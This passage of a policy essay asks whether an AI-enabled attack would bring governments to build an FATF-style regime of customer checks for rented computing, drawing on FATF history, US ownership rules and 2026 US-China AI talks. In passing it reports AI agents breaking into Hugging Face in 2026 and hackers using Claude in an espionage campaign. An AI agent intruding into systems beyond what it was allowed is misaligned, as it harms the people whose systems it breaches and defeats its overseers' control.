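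Setting the threshold is also difficult because the right number depends on how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of computing. A new training method that made computing ten times as effective would be a valuable secret, and a government might not want to explain why the threshold had to fall. It could recommend a lower number without giving reasons, but other countries would have less reason to accept it. Regulators can also estimate progress without seeing the methods, by comparing the computing that developers used with their models' test scores.

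Assessors could not learn from any of this whether a customer had described its project honestly. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring may one day allow close inspection of large training runs without exposing secrets, but Ansari says such privacy-preserving verification is not yet ready. For now, assessors could grade Corland on whether its providers knew who was renting their chips, but they would have to rely on customers' own accounts of what the chips were doing.

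## Would an AI-enabled attack bring governments to agree on it?

An AI-enabled attack would probably make governments act within weeks, as they did in 2001, but most would act alone or with close allies. The 2001 response depended on six conditions, and for compute only one of them, a supply of ready drafts, is fairly well met. Most of those drafts are for national rules. The United States and China began talking about AI risks in 2026, but neither appears to have offered to let other countries examine its data centres.

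| Condition | Autumn 2001 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A standing body with agreed standards | The FATF, with 40 Recommendations and 12 years of practice | None for compute |
| A draft ready for use | A UN convention that governments had already negotiated, and several bills in Congress | National rules and researchers' proposals, but no text that governments have negotiated |
| A Security Council able to act together | It adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously | Doubtful, except perhaps against a group with no state behind it |
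| A leading state willing to bind itself | The United States put new duties on its own banks | The United States puts duties on foreign data centres that serve its rivals |
| An enemy that all major powers opposed | Al-Qaida | Depends on the attacker |
| Clear attribution | Within days | Probably slower and more disputed |

The lack of a standing body would cause the longest delay. Governments would have to choose members, agree on a threshold for customer checks and find assessors before anyone could review a country. They could give the job to the FATF instead, since it has already extended its rules to estate agents, lawyers and crypto firms. But those businesses all handle money or property, so ministers would have to widen the FATF's mandate before it could set rules for identifying customers who rent 1,000 chips.

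The existing drafts would do more to help one country act than to help many countries agree. The US Commerce Department could finish its 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, and other governments could copy India's order. But the Security Council could write binding rules within 17 days of 9/11 partly because diplomats had already agreed on the wording of the 1999 terrorist financing convention. Researchers wrote the plans for an international compute body, and no government has negotiated over them yet.

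Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and Russia has opposed the United States, Britain and France on much of the Council's business since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the Council's main outside check on whether states obeyed them. This is a poor precedent for international review of data centres. The five can still unite against terrorists, as they did in 2019 when the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2462 on terrorist financing. After an AI-enabled attack by a stateless group, the Council might well order every state to make such attacks a crime. It is much less likely to let foreign inspectors check who rents chips in American or Chinese data centres.

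Russia and China had their own reasons to support rules against terrorism in 2001, since Russia was at war in Chechnya and China feared separatists in Xinjiang. A group that used AI to shut down hospitals in several countries might give them similar reasons to support customer checks. An attack by a government's own hackers would not, because any government that runs hacking operations has reason to keep its own compute rentals out of a customer register. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the espionage campaign it found in 2025, and other large powers also run hacking operations.

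### Whom governments would blame

The FBI published the names of the 19 hijackers three days after the 9/11 attacks, and by 2 October 2001 NATO's members had accepted the American evidence against al-Qaida. After an AI-enabled attack, investigators would have to identify the attacker, and governments would argue about whose technology was at fault.

Suppose a man in Jakarta downloads a Chinese open-weight model, runs it on American chips rented from a data centre in Malaysia, and uses it to shut down a hospital network in Australia. The United States could blame the model, China could blame the chips, and both could blame Malaysia. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and only blaming Malaysia leads directly to customer checks by compute providers.

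Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has already told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The public record does not support him. The hackers in the 2025 campaign used Claude, an American model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own. But if he blames Chinese models before a large attack, he will probably suspect them after one too.

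### China and Russia in the FATF

China's entry into the FATF gives some evidence of whether rival powers can review each other. In 2004 China helped Russia and several Central Asian states found the Eurasian Group, one of the regional bodies that apply the FATF's standards. It became an FATF observer in 2005, passed its first general law against money laundering in October 2006 and received FATF assessors late that year. The FATF admitted it as a member in June 2007, 18 years after the organization was founded. China therefore accepted outside review before it had a vote on the rules. A Chinese official was later FATF president for a year from July 2019.

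China's membership did not stop the FATF from acting against Pakistan, a friend of China. When the United States and its allies nominated Pakistan for the grey list in February 2018, China at first objected and then gave way, according to press reports. China has also remained subject to review itself. In April 2026 the Institute for Financial Integrity listed both China and the United States among the countries expecting assessors that year.

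Russia joined the FATF in 2003. The FATF suspended its membership on 24 February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, and still lists it as a suspended member (FATF 2026). It had never suspended a member before. It acted because of the war, which it said ran counter to its core principles, and not because of Russia's grades. Russia must still apply the standards and remains in the Eurasian Group. Ukraine has asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but the FATF has not done so.

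Peer review among rivals can therefore last a long time, and even a suspended member may stay partly inside the system. The Russian case also gives China a reason to be cautious about a compute body. If members can suspend a country over a war, they could suspend China in a crisis over Taiwan, and by then China might have shown them years of records about its data centres. Financial rules carry less of this risk because most governments gain when banks elsewhere refuse terrorists' money. But governments compete for computing power itself, so a list of its largest users is valuable to a rival even if everyone on it is innocent.

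### The United States under its own rules

The United States did more than any other country to press others to adopt the FATF's standards, but it has never fully met the one on company ownership. In 2016 assessors found "serious gaps that impede timely access to beneficial ownership information", according to FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*. Congress then passed a law creating a database of company owners, and companies began reporting to it on 1 January 2024. Within three months the FATF had raised the American grade on this standard from the lowest category to the second highest, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

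The next administration reversed most of this. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted American companies from reporting. In February 2026 it relieved banks of some of their duties to verify owners, as Goodwin's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief Order On Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026) describes. In August it made the exemption for American companies permanent.

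On 1 December 2026 the FATF published its new evaluation of the United States. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the evaluation at length, reports its findings on company ownership. The assessors graded the American results low, as in 2016. They noted that an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year must still report, compared with the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover. They also found that American states "generally do not collect" information on owners. The grade for the law itself, which had risen in 2024, fell back to partially compliant.

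FinCEN also plans to delete what it has collected about Americans. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption, and FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of them. Pycraft had found no public decision on the request by 1 December. FinCEN's reasons are privacy, information security and public trust, which are similar to the objections Americans raised against customer checks in 1999. Many commenters on the rule had asked for the deletion.

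The United States did well in the rest of the evaluation, getting one of the top two grades on nine of the 11 outcomes and on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that American courts convicted 104 people of terrorist financing between 2021 and 2025, and that TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions in time. American enforcement against banks is strong, but a bank or an investigator may not be able to find out who owns an American company.

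The United States now has three years to complete a list of reforms, including an end to the exemption for Americans. The trade journal Money Laundering Bulletin had asked in *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* whether the country would ever be grey-listed. That is unlikely, because the country has only ten weak grades for its laws and two weak outcomes, well short of the thresholds for review.

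Under the November export rule, a Swedish data centre has to trace its customers' owners. If a customer is a Delaware company, the state's register will not list its owners, and the company no longer has to report them to the federal database. The data centre would have to rely on what the customer tells it. If the American government wanted other countries to trace the owners of compute customers, its own law would make that difficult.

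On the other hand, the Trump administration let foreign officials spend nearly three weeks examining American financial supervision in March 2026. The FATF's regional bodies for the Asia-Pacific and the Caribbean took part. The Treasury responded by publicising the good grades. Washington evidently still tolerates peer review when the system is long established and the penalty is mild.

### How governments reacted in 2026

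No AI incident in 2026 caused mass harm, but several were serious enough to test how governments respond. The United States generally responded by talking to its main rival, asking its own companies for promises, and using binding law mostly against foreign competitors.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also quotes him warning against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

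The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements from the talks did not mention this. The Chinese state news agency gave a broader account, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks together, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

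If an attacker had rented chips in Shanghai, the American government could use the incident channel to ask Beijing who he was, much as financial intelligence units ask each other about bank customers. But those units can answer because banks must collect names and report suspicions. American compute providers have no general duty to collect such information, so the United States might have little to offer in return.

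The White House announced an accord with six technology companies on 29 September. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the pledge covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign. Even if every signatory keeps its promise, the accord will do little to identify people who rent chips.

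State legislatures have gone further than Congress. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and California already has SB 53. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires data centres to identify their customers. A state could add this requirement, but customers could avoid it by renting in another state.

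The only binding new federal rule on compute customers is the November export rule, which concerns Chinese and other restricted companies. The Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, and it took effect on the day Trump met Xi. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent saw no conflict between an agreement on military AI and competition over the technology. He may be right about a promise on military command, which requires neither side to give up chips. An agreement to review each other's compute customers would be harder to separate from the competition, because the United States uses the same checks to keep chips from Chinese companies.

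The next test is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December. A White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The G20 matters because it got the FATF to extend its rules to crypto firms, but it could hardly start something similar for compute without American consent.

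### Would a large attack change these positions?

Some people expect that an attack would bring governments to agree, and the events of 2001 support them. In May of that year Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, withdrew American support from much of an international campaign against tax havens. By October, under the same administration, he was asking the FATF to spread rules against terrorist financing around the world. American officials' statements about AI rules in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of the position they would take after an attack that killed thousands.

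Trump's statements also leave room for a change. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but after the Shenzhen summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His stated limit was that regulation must not destroy trillions of dollars of value, and a large attack could also destroy a lot of value. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was speaking about military accidents, but his argument applies at least as well to attacks.

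The opposing view is that compute is a strategic asset, and that governments will not open such assets to foreign review even after an attack. The 2001 rules were expensive and inconvenient for American banks, but if anything they strengthened the United States against other powers, because foreign banks needed accounts in New York. But a review of compute customers could expose companies' training plans to a rival power. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will accept considerable risk to stay ahead.

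An attack might even strengthen that belief. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. By that reasoning, the United States should respond to an attack that used a Chinese model by tightening export controls and speeding up its own AI work. Chinese officials could reason the same way about American models.

Both sides can accept that governments would act fast after an attack, so they disagree mainly about what governments would do. In 2001 governments built on existing drafts and institutions, which led to rules for every country's banks, including American ones. In 2026 the most developed American tool is an export rule against rivals. The Commerce Department could lower the rule's threshold or add countries within days, whereas an international agreement would have to start almost from nothing. The second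 view therefore seems stronger for the first months after an attack. It is less convincing for the following years, because a government that found its export rule had missed an attacker from a friendly country would have a reason to try something broader.

The response of governments would also depend on how the attacker worked. The 2001 hijackers used American banks, so tighter banking rules looked like an obvious answer. If an attacker rented many chips, customer checks by compute providers would look equally obvious. If the attacker used a hosted model or a home computer, governments would probably turn first to the developers, or to limits on publishing open-weight models.

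### How countries outside the FATF see it

A new body would need the cooperation of countries that did not help found it, and the FATF's record with such countries is mixed. Of its 38 member jurisdictions, only one, South Africa, is in Africa, and three are in Latin America. None of the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list after the October 2026 plenary is a member. Members can be listed too, as Türkiye was from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. But the pattern supports the complaint, which Caribbean governments have made since the first blacklist, that small countries are punished for breaking rules written by large ones.

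The treatment of company ownership shows why the complaint persists. When the FATF grey-listed Kuwait in February 2026, it asked for more accurate information on company owners. Ten months later it asked the United States for much the same thing without listing it. The FATF can defend the difference because the United States has fewer weak grades overall. But a banker in Kuwait may still notice that Kuwait's payments attract extra questions even though anonymous companies are easier to form in Delaware.

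Most governments outside the FATF have nevertheless adopted its standards. Fear of losing access to banks explains only part of this. The Security Council, which includes elected members from every region, urged all states in 2005 to apply the FATF's Recommendations. The regional bodies also let non-members help review their neighbours. It is hard to tell from the outside how many governments consider the system fair and how many only tolerate it.

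The FATF has recently tried to reduce the burden on the poorest countries. The Tribune reports that it agreed at its October 2026 plenary to tailor its assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they can concentrate on the reforms that matter most. A compute body could avoid part of this problem, because few poor countries host large data centres. But those that hope to attract them might see the checks as a way for rich countries to protect their lead. The November rule already requires licences for chips going to five countries, none of which had a say in it.

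### Three possible outcomes

The most likely result is a rule made by one state, probably the United States. The Commerce Department already has the 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, its unfinished proposal and its export powers, so soon after an attack it could require American providers to identify foreign customers. It could also question foreign data centres through the companies that supply their chips. Checks on American customers would be harder to require and would probably need an act of Congress. An American rule would cover much of the world's AI computing, since five American companies own most of it. But other countries could choose whether to cooperate, and they would have no way to examine how well the United States applied the rule.

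Countries that supply chips and chip-making machines could instead form a club of allies. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would be the essential members, and Britain and the rest of the European Union would be natural additions. The FATF began similarly in 1989, with the G7, the European Commission and eight other countries. Members of a compute club would have to review one another, so the United States would have to let allied assessors examine checks at data centres in Virginia. The banking evaluation suggests this is possible. A club seems most likely if an attack struck several allies at once, or if the attacker had rented chips in one allied country to harm another.

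A near-universal regime would also have to include China. A threat to withhold chips could not force China to join, because American export rules already bar it from the most advanced ones. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own supply. China would have to decide that joining served its interests, as it did when it joined the FATF in 2007. It might find the legal changes easier than the United States would, since Chinese law already requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

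Taiwan's status would be another obstacle, because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and China rejects its claim to separate membership of international bodies. The FATF's compromise is that Taiwan belongs to the regional Asia/Pacific Group, which evaluates it under the name Chinese Taipei, but isn't a member of the FATF itself. A compute body with no regional groups would need another arrangement.

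A regime that included China would probably require an attack that both governments feared could happen to them, by a group that neither supported, with evidence that both accepted. Even then it would probably start small, perhaps with a common list of facts that providers record and governments exchange through the incident channel. Peer review could come later, as it did in finance, where the FATF first reviewed Chinese banks almost two decades after its founding.
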